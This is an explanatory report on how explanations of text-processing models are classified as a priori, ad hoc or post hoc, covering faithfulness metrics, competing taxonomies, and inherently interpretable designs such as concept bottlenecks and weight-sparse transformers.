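# A Priori, Ad Hoc and Post Hoc Explanations in Text-Processing Systems

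## What the three kinds of explanation are

Explainability research in natural language processing studies how people can find out why a program that works on text gave a particular output. Such programs include classifiers, which sort text into categories like "spam" and "not spam", and language models, which write text. Most are now neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers. People can't read the reasons for an output from those numbers. Developers can provide explanations in three ways. They can build a model simple enough for people to read, which gives an a priori explanation. They can design a model to produce an ad hoc explanation while it makes its prediction. Or they can run a further procedure on a finished model to get a post hoc explanation. Authors use these terms differently, and some use "ad hoc" to mean nearly the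 opposite.

### From words to probabilities

A text program first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ICE* (2026), which compares explanations across languages and models, points out that splitting a word into many tokens spreads any score for that word thinly across them. The examples below treat each word as one token.

A neural network then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. In a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, call the standard architecture for large language models, a stack of layers mixes these vectors, so that the vector for "good" ends up carrying information about the "not" in front of it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the last step compactly. The network multiplies the final vector h by a learned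 vector W for each possible output y, and the result is one score per output, called a logit:

logit(y) = h · W(y)

A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

A sentiment classifier has two possible outputs, "positive" and "negative". Predicting the next word is also classification, but with a very large number of classes, because any token in the language model's vocabulary is a possible output. Heintz's (2026) university lecture slides, *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics*, give the example "and thanks for all the", after which "fish" has a probability of 0.70, "memories" 0.10 and "support" 0.05. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

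All of this is ordinary arithmetic, and anyone with access to the model can print every number, but the numbers do not correspond to anything people have a name for. Bourgeade's *Interprétabilité A Priori et Explicabilité A Posteriori* contrasts two vectors for the word "cat". One has dimensions that a person can label, such as "animal", "feline" and "pet". The other is the dense kind that neural networks normally use, and its dimensions are labelled only with question marks. Madsen and colleagues explain that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing in it leads the network to organise its vectors into meaningful units. A model is a black box if people cannot follow its path from input to output by inspecting it.

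### One task, explained three ways

The oldest kind of readable model is a table of weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, where the task is to decide whether a film review is positive. Their program reduces a short review to six features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant. They invented the weights for the illustration; a real program would learn them from labelled reviews.

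| Feature | Value in this review | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
| Constant | | | +0.1 |

The contributions sum to z = 0.83. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts this sum into a probability of 0.70, so the program calls the review positive. The table is both the a priori explanation and the whole model. It also lets a reader see that the program calls this review positive only because it is long enough, which is questionable. Without the 2.93 points for length, the sum would be −2.1 and the probability about 0.11.

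To give an ad hoc explanation, a model has to do more than output a label. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built such a model from two neural networks trained together. A "generator" selects some of the words in a review, and an "encoder" predicts the rating from those words alone. The selected words, here called the extract, are the explanation. For a beer whose look earned five stars, the extract should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody marked such phrases in the training data. Training rewarded extracts that were short, formed connected phrases and still allowed an accurate prediction. The extract doesn't explain why the generator chose those words, since the generator is a neural network too. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also produces an ad hoc explanation, in free text instead of an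 extract.

A post hoc explanation starts from a finished classifier that produces labels without explaining them. One simple procedure deletes a word from the review, runs the classifier again and records how much the score changes. Repeating this for every word gives a list of attributions, one number per word. A twenty-word review takes twenty-one runs, including one on the full text. Calderon and Reichart (2024) note in their survey, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, that such methods work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. The drawback is that the explanation plays no part in the prediction, and the classifier would have given the same label without it.

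These explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model works on any input. The weight column in the table above is global, since the same weights apply to every review. The contribution column is local, as are extracts and lists of deletion effects. Most explanations in the research are local. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, counted 46 local explanations among the 50 papers they reviewed. The better kind depends on the reader. In Calderon and Reichart's example, a physician wants to know about a particular patient, while a scientist who uses the model to study a wider phenomenon wants the general pattern. Researchers can sometimes produce a global explanation by averaging local effects over a whole collection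 of texts.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Earlier work had often conflated the two. The paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a classifier's decisions. The generator will produce text that resembles those explanations, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the classifier did. The paper also describes a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason. If the reason is plausible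 but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reason at all.

An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would be a sign of a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier reached that answer. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

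Usefulness also matters, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists it as a third property, called "utility". But each property needs its own test, and faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly and compare the explanation with it. Researchers rely on indirect measures instead, and Sun describes the validity of these measures as an open problem.

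### Two scores, and the "not good" example

The most widely used measures for extracts come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. The idea is to change the input and watch the model's confidence. Let x be the full text, r the extract, and m the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Then:

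sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it receives only the extract. A small drop is good, so a low sufficiency score means that the extract suffices. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the model receives everything except the extract, and a large drop is good. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the extract that supposedly explained its prediction.

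A toy black box shows the scores at work, and later sections return to it. It classifies texts made from the words "not" and "good", and gives these probabilities:

| Input | Probability of "positive" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty text) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

No table with one weight per word can reproduce this behaviour. Whatever the neighbouring words, "not" would lower the odds of "positive" a little and "good" would raise them ninefold, so "not good" would get a probability of about 0.86 of being positive. Bourgeade gives the example of a review that begins "This movie was not good!" and goes on to negate many more positive words, where adding up the positive words would give the wrong sentiment. A readable model can handle such a combination if its designer thinks to add a feature for it.

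For "not good" the black box predicts "negative" with a probability of 0.9. Take "not" as the extract. On its own it gives "negative" a probability of 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Without it only "good" remains, at 0.1, so its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The extract "good" gets the same two numbers the other way round:

| Extract | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
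|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The word "not" is the better explanation on both scores, which matches how an English speaker would explain the verdict. However, marking more of the evidence can lower comprehensiveness, the score that is supposed to reward marking all of it. If the extract is the whole text, sufficiency is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness falls to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, because the empty text leaves the model undecided while "good" alone leads it to the opposite answer.

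Many methods rank words instead of choosing an extract. DeYoung and colleagues score these methods by taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the ranking as extracts and averaging the results. On film reviews, they compared attention, the weights that a network computes when it combines its token vectors, with LIME, a post hoc method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Attention was more plausible, agreeing better with the passages people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME was more faithful by comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for a random ranking), and the two were almost level on sufficiency. Researchers still use both faithfulness scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large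 Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models.

### What happens when words go missing

Both scores depend on the model's output for texts with words missing, and people rarely write such texts. An input unlike those in a model's training data is called an off-distribution input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain one of its predictions, a researcher replaces the word with a special "mask" token and compares the two outputs. But the mask token never occurred in the sentiment data, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the random numbers from which training started and on settings the developer chose. These therefore affect the explanation too.

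An earlier objection held that nobody can tell whether a model's confidence drops because information is missing or because the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak, because for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. They object instead that readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data about those words, when on off-distribution inputs it partly reflects chance.

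The toy black box has the same weakness. "Good" is a plausible one-word review, but "not" is hardly a review, so its probability of 0.4 may mean very little. Suppose a second training run produced 0.2 for "not" and left every other value unchanged. The sufficiency of "not" would improve from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the model's prediction for "not good" would be the same. The comprehensiveness of "not" would stay at 0.8, since it depends only on the values for "good" and the full text.

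Faithfulness scores also depend on how words are removed, so scores from different removal methods are not comparable. A researcher can delete a word, replace it with a mask token, set its vector to zero, or average the model's output over plausible replacements. *ICE* compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. On Hindi, the faithfulness score for GPT-2, an early language model, rose slightly, from 65.4 to 68.8 per cent, while the score for the newer Llama 3.1 dropped to 35.1 per cent, low enough for *ICE* to class the explanations as "anti-faithful".

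Hase and colleagues propose to remedy this by training the model on incomplete texts. They added to each batch of training examples a copy with most of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing words. Madsen and colleagues build the same idea into Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens, so a masked position is a normal input for it. Both approaches require the developer to act before or during training. Someone who wants a post hoc explanation of an existing model usually has to use off-distribution inputs or retrain the model, and retraining alters the model they wanted to explain.

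## How the classification is drawn and where it is unclear

Most published classifications divide explanations into only two kinds, models that people can read and procedures that explain models people can't read. They differ on where to put an explanation that a model produces while it predicts.

### From two kinds to three

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" A model is transparent as a whole if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is transparent in its parts if each can be described in words, such as a branch of a decision tree for patients with high blood pressure. Its training can also be transparent, as with linear models, where training can be proven to reach a single solution. People have none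 of these forms of transparency. When they give reasons for a decision, the explanation is post hoc and may come from a different process than the decision did. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute, since some post hoc techniques are used to investigate what a model's parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

*What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (2017) took the Latin terms "ante hoc" (before the event in question) and "post hoc" (after it) from law. Its ante hoc examples include linear regression and decision trees, and its post hoc examples include LIME. The "event" could be the training of the model or a single prediction, and this ambiguity causes much of the later confusion.

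A 2019 survey by Carvalho and colleagues, which Søgaard (2021) examines in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, uses three stages called pre-model, in-model and post-model. Lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) use nearly the same ones. These stages match a priori, ad hoc and post hoc only superficially. Pre-model work analyses the data before a model exists, so readable models and models that explain themselves both fall under "in-model".

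Surveys of language processing mostly distinguished two kinds of explanation but defined the boundary between them differently. Danilevsky and colleagues call an explanation "self-explaining" if it arises with the prediction, from information the model emits while making it, and post hoc if it needs an additional operation afterwards. By this definition, 36 of their 50 papers are self-explaining and 14 are post hoc. The self-explaining group includes both decision trees and neural networks with attention, so it combines a priori and ad hoc explanations.

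Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, classify methods by when the explaining component is developed. A "joint" method trains it along with the main model, while a post hoc method adds it after the main model is complete. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), this difference matters because a component trained together with the predictor influences what the predictor learns, whereas a post hoc method leaves the predictor unchanged.

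Calderon and Reichart call an explanation "intrinsic" if it forms during the prediction and the model relies on it. They allow an intrinsic model to be partly opaque, although authors outside language processing often reserve "interpretable" for transparent models. Bourgeade is stricter and contrasts *interprétabilité a priori*, where reading the model is the explanation, with *explicabilité a posteriori*. He treats the two as ends of a spectrum and places at the a posteriori end any text that a model learns to generate jointly with its predictions.

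The same methods therefore end up on different sides:

| Method | Danilevsky and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Calderon and Reichart | Bourgeade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic readable models | Self-explaining | No category | Intrinsic | A priori |
| Attention weights | Self-explaining | Joint | Post hoc | Not placed |
| Explanatory text written by the model | Self-explaining | Joint | Intrinsic | A posteriori |
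| Saliency maps, which score each word's influence | Both sides | Post hoc | Post hoc | A posteriori |

Saliency maps appear on both sides in the first column, probably because Danilevsky and colleagues sorted whole papers, and two papers can use the same technique differently. The disagreement over attention is more serious. A network computes its attention weights while it predicts, which makes them self-explaining or joint. But a person usually has to extract and display them afterwards, and the network was not necessarily designed to explain anything.

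Some recent work further divides models designed to be interpretable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) separates inherent interpretability from ante hoc methods such as concept bottlenecks, which are explainable only because a developer intervenes in their design. De Falco and Sannino (2025), in *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models*, introduce the terms "strong" and "weak" interpretability to describe the methods they survey.

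The closest match to the threefold classification is in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which compares the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of whatever it explains, t_X:

- before, or ante hoc: t_E < t_X
- during: t_E = t_X
- after, or post hoc: t_E > t_X

This definition classifies an explanation by when it occurs rather than how it was made. Suppose a bank fits a surrogate model to its finished loan classifier and uses it to tell customers in advance what the classifier will base its decisions on. That explanation is ante hoc under this definition because it precedes the decision, but post hoc under the definitions used in this report because it took a further step after training. No standard source uses the names a priori, ad hoc and post hoc together.

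### Opposite uses of "ad hoc"

"Ad hoc" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. "Ante hoc" and "post hoc" mean "before this" and "after this", but "ad hoc" means "for this" and does not refer to time, so authors have used it for whichever category they needed to name.

Jeyasothy's French doctoral thesis (2024) uses "ad hoc" for methods that build the explanation while they build the model. The main examples are decision trees and linear models, which count as a priori in this report. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) use the term for nearly the reverse in *Identifier le "bon" niveau d'explicabilité pour une situation donnée*. Their abstract lists input perturbation and saliency maps as "ad hoc" tools, while their technical section calls saliency maps and LIME "post hoc". Their definitions also give "ad hoc explainability" as another name for local explanation. An English description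 of the same framework by Télécom Paris, where several of them work, has "post-hoc" where the French abstract has "ad hoc".

Søgaard also uses "ad hoc" for the post hoc category, reporting that Danilevsky and colleagues call their two categories "self-explaining" and "ad hoc". Their paper calls the second category "post-hoc". Søgaard also reports that they count most attribution methods as global, but their table classifies 27 of the 29 papers on feature importance as local.

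The term "ante hoc" is not much better defined. According to *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023), the term mixes demands on the model with properties of the explanation, and how opaque a model is depends on its use and audience. Newer terms include "pre hoc" and "co hoc", which refer to ways of training a black box with help from an interpretable model. The meanings of these terms vary between texts, so readers have to check the examples in each one.

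### Søgaard's objections

Søgaard objects to the distinction between intrinsic and post hoc methods itself, so better names would not resolve the objection. Søgaard reviewed ten taxonomies published between 2018 and 2021 and found each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Most of them combine this distinction with the one between local and global explanations. Søgaard argues that "post hoc" then changes meaning, because it means after inference (once the model has processed a particular input) for local methods but after training for global ones.

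A probe, which is an example of the global case, is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information. Researchers normally train a probe separately, after the network is finished, and it need not refer to any particular prediction. A list of deletion effects, by contrast, explains one prediction and has to come after it.

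The surveys' definitions show the same ambiguity. Danilevsky and colleagues place post hoc operations after the prediction, while Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), who survey post hoc methods for language processing, place them after the model has learned. Most methods fit both definitions, because people usually explain the predictions of finished models. The definitions disagree when a model learns during training to justify its answers and writes each justification after the answer. The justification is then post hoc under the first definition, because it follows the prediction, but not under the second, because the model learned to produce it during training.

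Søgaard's second difficulty is that training has no sharp boundary. It is unclear whether a probe is intrinsic or post hoc if it is trained together with the main model during the last epoch, the final pass through the training data. Starting the probe's training earlier or later gives a continuum of cases. A real example is TracIn, which estimates how much individual training examples influenced a prediction. It uses several checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training, so some of its information comes from before training ended.

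Some of the taxonomies also contain redundant categories. Carvalho and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from post hoc methods, and make the same distinction again under the names in-model and post-model. Their pre-model category cannot be local or global, since it involves no model. Other taxonomies separate model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, from model-specific ones. Søgaard points out that every model-agnostic method is post hoc, because an intrinsic method has to fit the architecture it trains with.

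A model-specific method can still be post hoc. Calderon and Reichart, for example, classify probes as both. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a method working on only one specific model is "likely an *intrinsic explanation*". Probes fit this rule if "method" means the general technique, since researchers can train a new probe for almost any network, even though each trained probe is specific to one. Still, the example shows that how widely a method applies is a poor substitute for asking how the method produces its explanation.

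Some classifications also mix different kinds of criteria in one list. A 2020 survey by Kotonya and Toni sorted explanations into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation. The first category is defined by a part of the model, and the other two by the form of the explanation. Rules derived from attention weights therefore belong to two categories.

Søgaard found six methods that more than one survey had classified, and the surveys disagreed about four of them. The sample is small, and some of the disagreement is unrelated to the line between intrinsic and post hoc methods. For LIME, the surveys disagree about scope, since one calls it both local and global. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through the layers to the input words, supports Søgaard's case better, because Danilevsky and colleagues list it as both self-explaining and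 post hoc.

### Classifying by the calculation instead

Søgaard keeps the distinction between local and global methods but redefines it. A method is global if it includes an "inductive" step, which means fitting new parameters to a sample of data, as a probe does. Otherwise it is local. The second dimension is the direction of the calculation. A forward pass runs from the input to the output, as in ordinary prediction. A backward pass runs from the output towards the input, as in training, where it is used to work out how to adjust the weights.

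| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, deletion effects, LIME | Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Global | Probes, clustering of internal vectors | Sparse training, which leaves most weights at zero |

The scheme can be applied without deciding when training ended, and it supports some general conclusions. Local backward methods always produce attributions, because a backward pass returns one quantity for each part of the input. Methods in different cells cannot be mathematically equivalent, so a researcher looking for equivalent methods only has to compare those within the same cell.

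More surprisingly, Søgaard concludes that only global methods can be unfaithful. The argument is that a global method fits something to the model, and the fit can be poor, while a local method just reads off a quantity, which people can at worst misinterpret. In the toy black box, removing "not" from "not good" lowers confidence by 0.8, and that figure is correct by definition. But a user who takes it as a measure of how much "not" mattered to the model may still be wrong. Most tests of faithfulness try to detect this mistake, which Søgaard's definition reclassifies as misinterpretation but does not prevent.

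LIME is hard to place in this scheme. It explains a single prediction by fitting the parameters of a simple model, an inductive step that should make it global under the formal definition. Søgaard lists it as local, presumably because it needs only one real input to start from. Yet the fitted model can match the black box poorly, so a method listed as local can be unfaithful in Søgaard's own sense.

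The scheme's biggest drawback is that it does not separate explanations the model uses from those it does not. Attention weights and deletion effects are in the same cell, although the network calculates its prediction with the attention weights and never uses the deletion effects. This is the most important difference for someone deciding whether to build an explainable model or explain an existing one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly argues that post hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training does not guarantee they will, because it never required the model to support them.

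### Three questions to ask of any method

The older classification becomes usable again if "before" and "after" always refer to a stated event. Three questions are enough for most methods:

1. When training ends, is the explanation already in place, or at least the part of the model that will produce it?
2. Does the explanation exist before the model receives an input, arise during the prediction, or come after it?
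3. Does the prediction depend on the explanation? In other words, if someone changed the explanation and nothing else, could the prediction change?

An a priori explanation is in place when training ends, before any input arrives, and it determines the prediction. For example, if a film-review classifier uses a table of weights, changing a weight changes the program. For an ad hoc explanation, training puts the mechanism in place, but the content is produced during the prediction, and the prediction should depend on it. An explanation is post hoc if training provides neither the explanation nor its mechanism, or if it comes after the prediction, even if the model learned to produce it during training.

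| Method | In place when training ends? | When does it arise? | Does the prediction depend on it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight table or small decision tree | Yes | Before any input | Yes | A priori |
| Concept bottleneck | Yes | Final weights before, concept scores during | Yes | A priori from the concepts onwards |
| Extract chosen by a generator | Yes | During | Yes | Ad hoc |
| Attention weights | Yes | During | Partly, and researchers dispute how far | Ad hoc |
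| Chain of thought | Yes | During, before the answer | Possibly | Ad hoc |
| Justification written after the answer | Yes | After | No | Post hoc |
| Deletion effects | No | After | No | Post hoc |
| Gradients | No | After | No | Post hoc |
| LIME | No | After | No | Post hoc |
| TracIn | No, though it needs saved checkpoints | After | No | Post hoc |
| Probe trained on a finished model | No | After training, apart from any one prediction | No | Post hoc |
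| Probe trained during the last epoch | Yes | During or after | No | Unclear |

The first two answers usually follow from how the method works, but the third can require an experiment. The third answer for chain of thought is "possibly" because a language model can write its reasoning before its answer and still give the answer it would have given without the reasoning.

Order alone is enough to classify an explanation written after the answer, because the explanation can no longer affect that answer. Bourgeade calls this order rationalising and the opposite order reasoning. Explaining first is more faithful in principle, although the explanation can hide shortcuts. Explaining afterwards is easier to add to an existing model, but the model can more easily make up a plausible explanation. Calderon and Reichart count both orders as intrinsic, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement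 that the model rely on the explanation.

TracIn can also be classified with these questions. It needs copies of the model saved during training, but the calculation is done afterwards and the prediction doesn't use the result. Søgaard's probe can't be classified this way. If its errors also adjust the main network during the last epoch, the probe helps shape the model, as a joint component would. But after training, predictions don't pass through the probe, and changing its output wouldn't change them. It fits none of the three definitions, so giving the answers to the three questions is more informative than choosing a name.

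Concept bottleneck models are also hard to classify, because only part of the model is interpretable. One for film reviews might first use a neural network to score concepts such as "acting" and "plot", then combine the scores with a table of weights. A reader can check every step from the scores to the verdict, but the table doesn't show why the network gave the acting a low score.

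## Models built to be read, and how that claim is checked

People can follow every step a word-count classifier takes from the words to the label. Newer designs use a neural network for the early steps and make only the later ones readable. These designs are usually more accurate, but readers have to trust the steps they can't follow.

### Adding up word weights

A linear word-count classifier works like the earlier table of weights for film reviews, but it has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. With a constant b, the sum is:

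z = b + Σ weight(w) × count(w)

The sigmoid function then turns z into a probability, as before.

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, the list of weights is too long to read. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training objective, which becomes the prediction error plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A word keeps its weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. All other weights become exactly zero, and a large enough λ leaves a sparse model whose remaining weights a person can read.

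Since the weights are the whole model, its weakness with negation is easy to calculate. Suppose someone fits such a classifier to the toy black box. The empty text, with a probability of 0.5, fixes b at 0, and the two single words fix the weights:

weight("not") = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

weight("good") = ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20

The sum for "not good" is +1.79, which gives the earlier probability of 0.86. To match the black box's 0.1, the sum would have to be −2.20. A developer can add a feature for the pair "not good" with a weight of −3.99, and the classifier then matches all four values. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, and the new feature doesn't affect "not very good".

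Bourgeade also uses the simplicity of linear models to look for shortcuts in datasets, meaning words that happen to go with one label. The task in one dataset, SNLI, is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. The people who wrote its examples often produced a contradiction just by adding "not" or "nobody", and models that receive only the second sentence get about 67 per cent of answers right, roughly twice the rate of guessing. Such words get large weights in a linear model, where they are easy to see, while a neural network could rely on them without anyone noticing.

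### Word vectors with readable dimensions

A word-count classifier treats "pope" and "bishop" as unrelated words. Word vectors capture the relationship, but people can't name the dimensions of ordinary ones. Non-negative matrix factorisation produces vectors whose dimensions often do have a recognisable meaning:

1. Count how often each word occurs near every other word in a large collection of texts. Bourgeade used Wikipedia. The counts form a table X with one row per word.
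2. Find two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is as close as possible to X, so that X ≈ W × H.
3. Use each row of W as the vector for one word. Each row of H is a pattern of neighbouring words, and the vector says how much of each pattern the word needs.
4. To name a dimension, list the words that have the highest values on it.

Without negative numbers, patterns add up and cannot cancel each other out. In a made-up example, the "bird" pattern consists of 3 occurrences of "feather" and 2 of "nest", and the "church" pattern of 4 occurrences of "altar". If the vector for "cardinal" has a value of 1 for "bird" and 2 for "church", the model predicts 3 occurrences of "feather", 2 of "nest" and 8 of "altar". A reader can see both meanings of the word in its vector. However, other factorisations with different patterns can fit the same table.

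Bourgeade put a linear classifier on top of such vectors and tested it on five tasks, including film reviews, sarcasm and SNLI. The results were surprisingly good for such a simple model, though far below those of specialised ones. Because the classifier adds up contributions, it still misreads "not good". Bourgeade suggests developing readable vectors that also represent structure, such as negation.

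### Concepts between the text and the verdict

A concept bottleneck leaves negation and context to a neural network and makes only the steps after it readable. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built one for text classification from RoBERTa, an existing language model:

1. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class. For restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp this gave 248 concepts, such as "overpriced" and "generous portion sizes".
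2. They used a separate model E, which turns any text into a vector, to score how well each concept c fits each training text x: s(c, x) = E(c) · E(x).
3. They corrected these scores by setting a score to zero if it was negative or if the concept belonged to a different class from the text.
4. They trained RoBERTa and an added layer to reproduce the corrected scores. The layer's output for concept c, with negative values replaced by zero, is a(c, x).
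5. They trained a sparse linear layer to calculate a score for each class y from these outputs:

score(y) = b(y) + Σ W(y, c) × a(c, x)

A concept's contribution to a class is W(y, c) × a(c, x). People can read these contributions like the word weights above, but they can't see how RoBERTa computed a(c, x). On four datasets, the classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's, and slightly higher on two of them. Without the correction in step 3, accuracy was about 3.5 points lower.

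### Language models with readable parts

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and no list of concepts covers all the information that choice requires. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed neurons alongside the named concepts in their text-generating version, which is built on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3. The output layer uses both. There are only a few named concepts, such as the four topics of a news dataset.

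Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained from scratch at the company Guide Labs, has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. To make the list, they had a language model attach some 500 million short tags to 44 million passages, grouped tags with similar meanings, and had the language model name each group. Another model then labelled the training text with the resulting concepts. Steerling divides the network's final vector h into three parts:

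h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by that concept's score, u is the same for the unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The logit for an output token y is h · W(y), so it divides in the same way:

logit(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

The term for k divides further into one contribution per concept, so a user can see how much "Mediterranean cuisine", for example, raised the score of a particular word. Each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

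In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code without naming anything in advance. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

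One circuit selects the single or double quotation mark that closes quoted text. An early layer calculates two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, but nobody can read it directly from the model. Finding it took a pruning algorithm and about a day of a researcher's work, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple. The weights are an a priori explanation in principle, but the description people use requires a further step after training.

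The table compares the three designs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Model | Size | What people can read | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck on Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters | Scores for a few topics or sentiments, and their weights for each output token | Perplexity of 13.0 instead of 6.6 on Yelp reviews and 18.3 instead of 12.5 on news |
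| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Each concept's contribution to each token's logit | Average benchmark score of 51.6, against 48.2 to 67.3 for six similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | Single connections, and circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model of similar ability |

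Sun and colleagues consider their differences in perplexity harmless, because text that isn't fluent can reach values around 500. It is harder to determine how much Steerling's readability reduces its performance, since the other models also differ in training data and design. But Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew. They also tried removing ε to force every prediction through the concepts, but performance fell so much that they kept it. OpenAI's approach has the clearest limit, because Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

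### Rudin's case for readable models, and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine, call for readable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Sokol and Vogt summarise her argument in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate model, and nothing guarantees that it is true of the original. If developers restrict a model to a form that respects the rules of its field, they can judge whether it deserves trust and tell others how it works. A hospital might require that an additional symptom never lowers a patient's predicted risk, and anyone could check this in a table of weights.

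In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting this argument at face value and regard inherent interpretability as "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, which some researchers called inherently interpretable before others cast doubt on its faithfulness. They want explanations from readable models to pass the same tests as post hoc ones.

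The reply does little damage to Rudin's case for a short table of weights, because a reader can repeat the whole calculation. It matters much more for concept bottlenecks, where a neural network calculates the scores and someone else has supplied the names. Madsen and colleagues break the claim down into five conditions that people can check separately:

- **Nativeness:** the model uses the quantities in the explanation to calculate its output.
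- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much an edit will change the output, within a stated margin of error.
- **Validity:** the edits are of a kind that the model met in training.
- **Interpretation:** the names describe what the quantities represent.
- **Coverage:** the quantities account for at least a stated share of the output.

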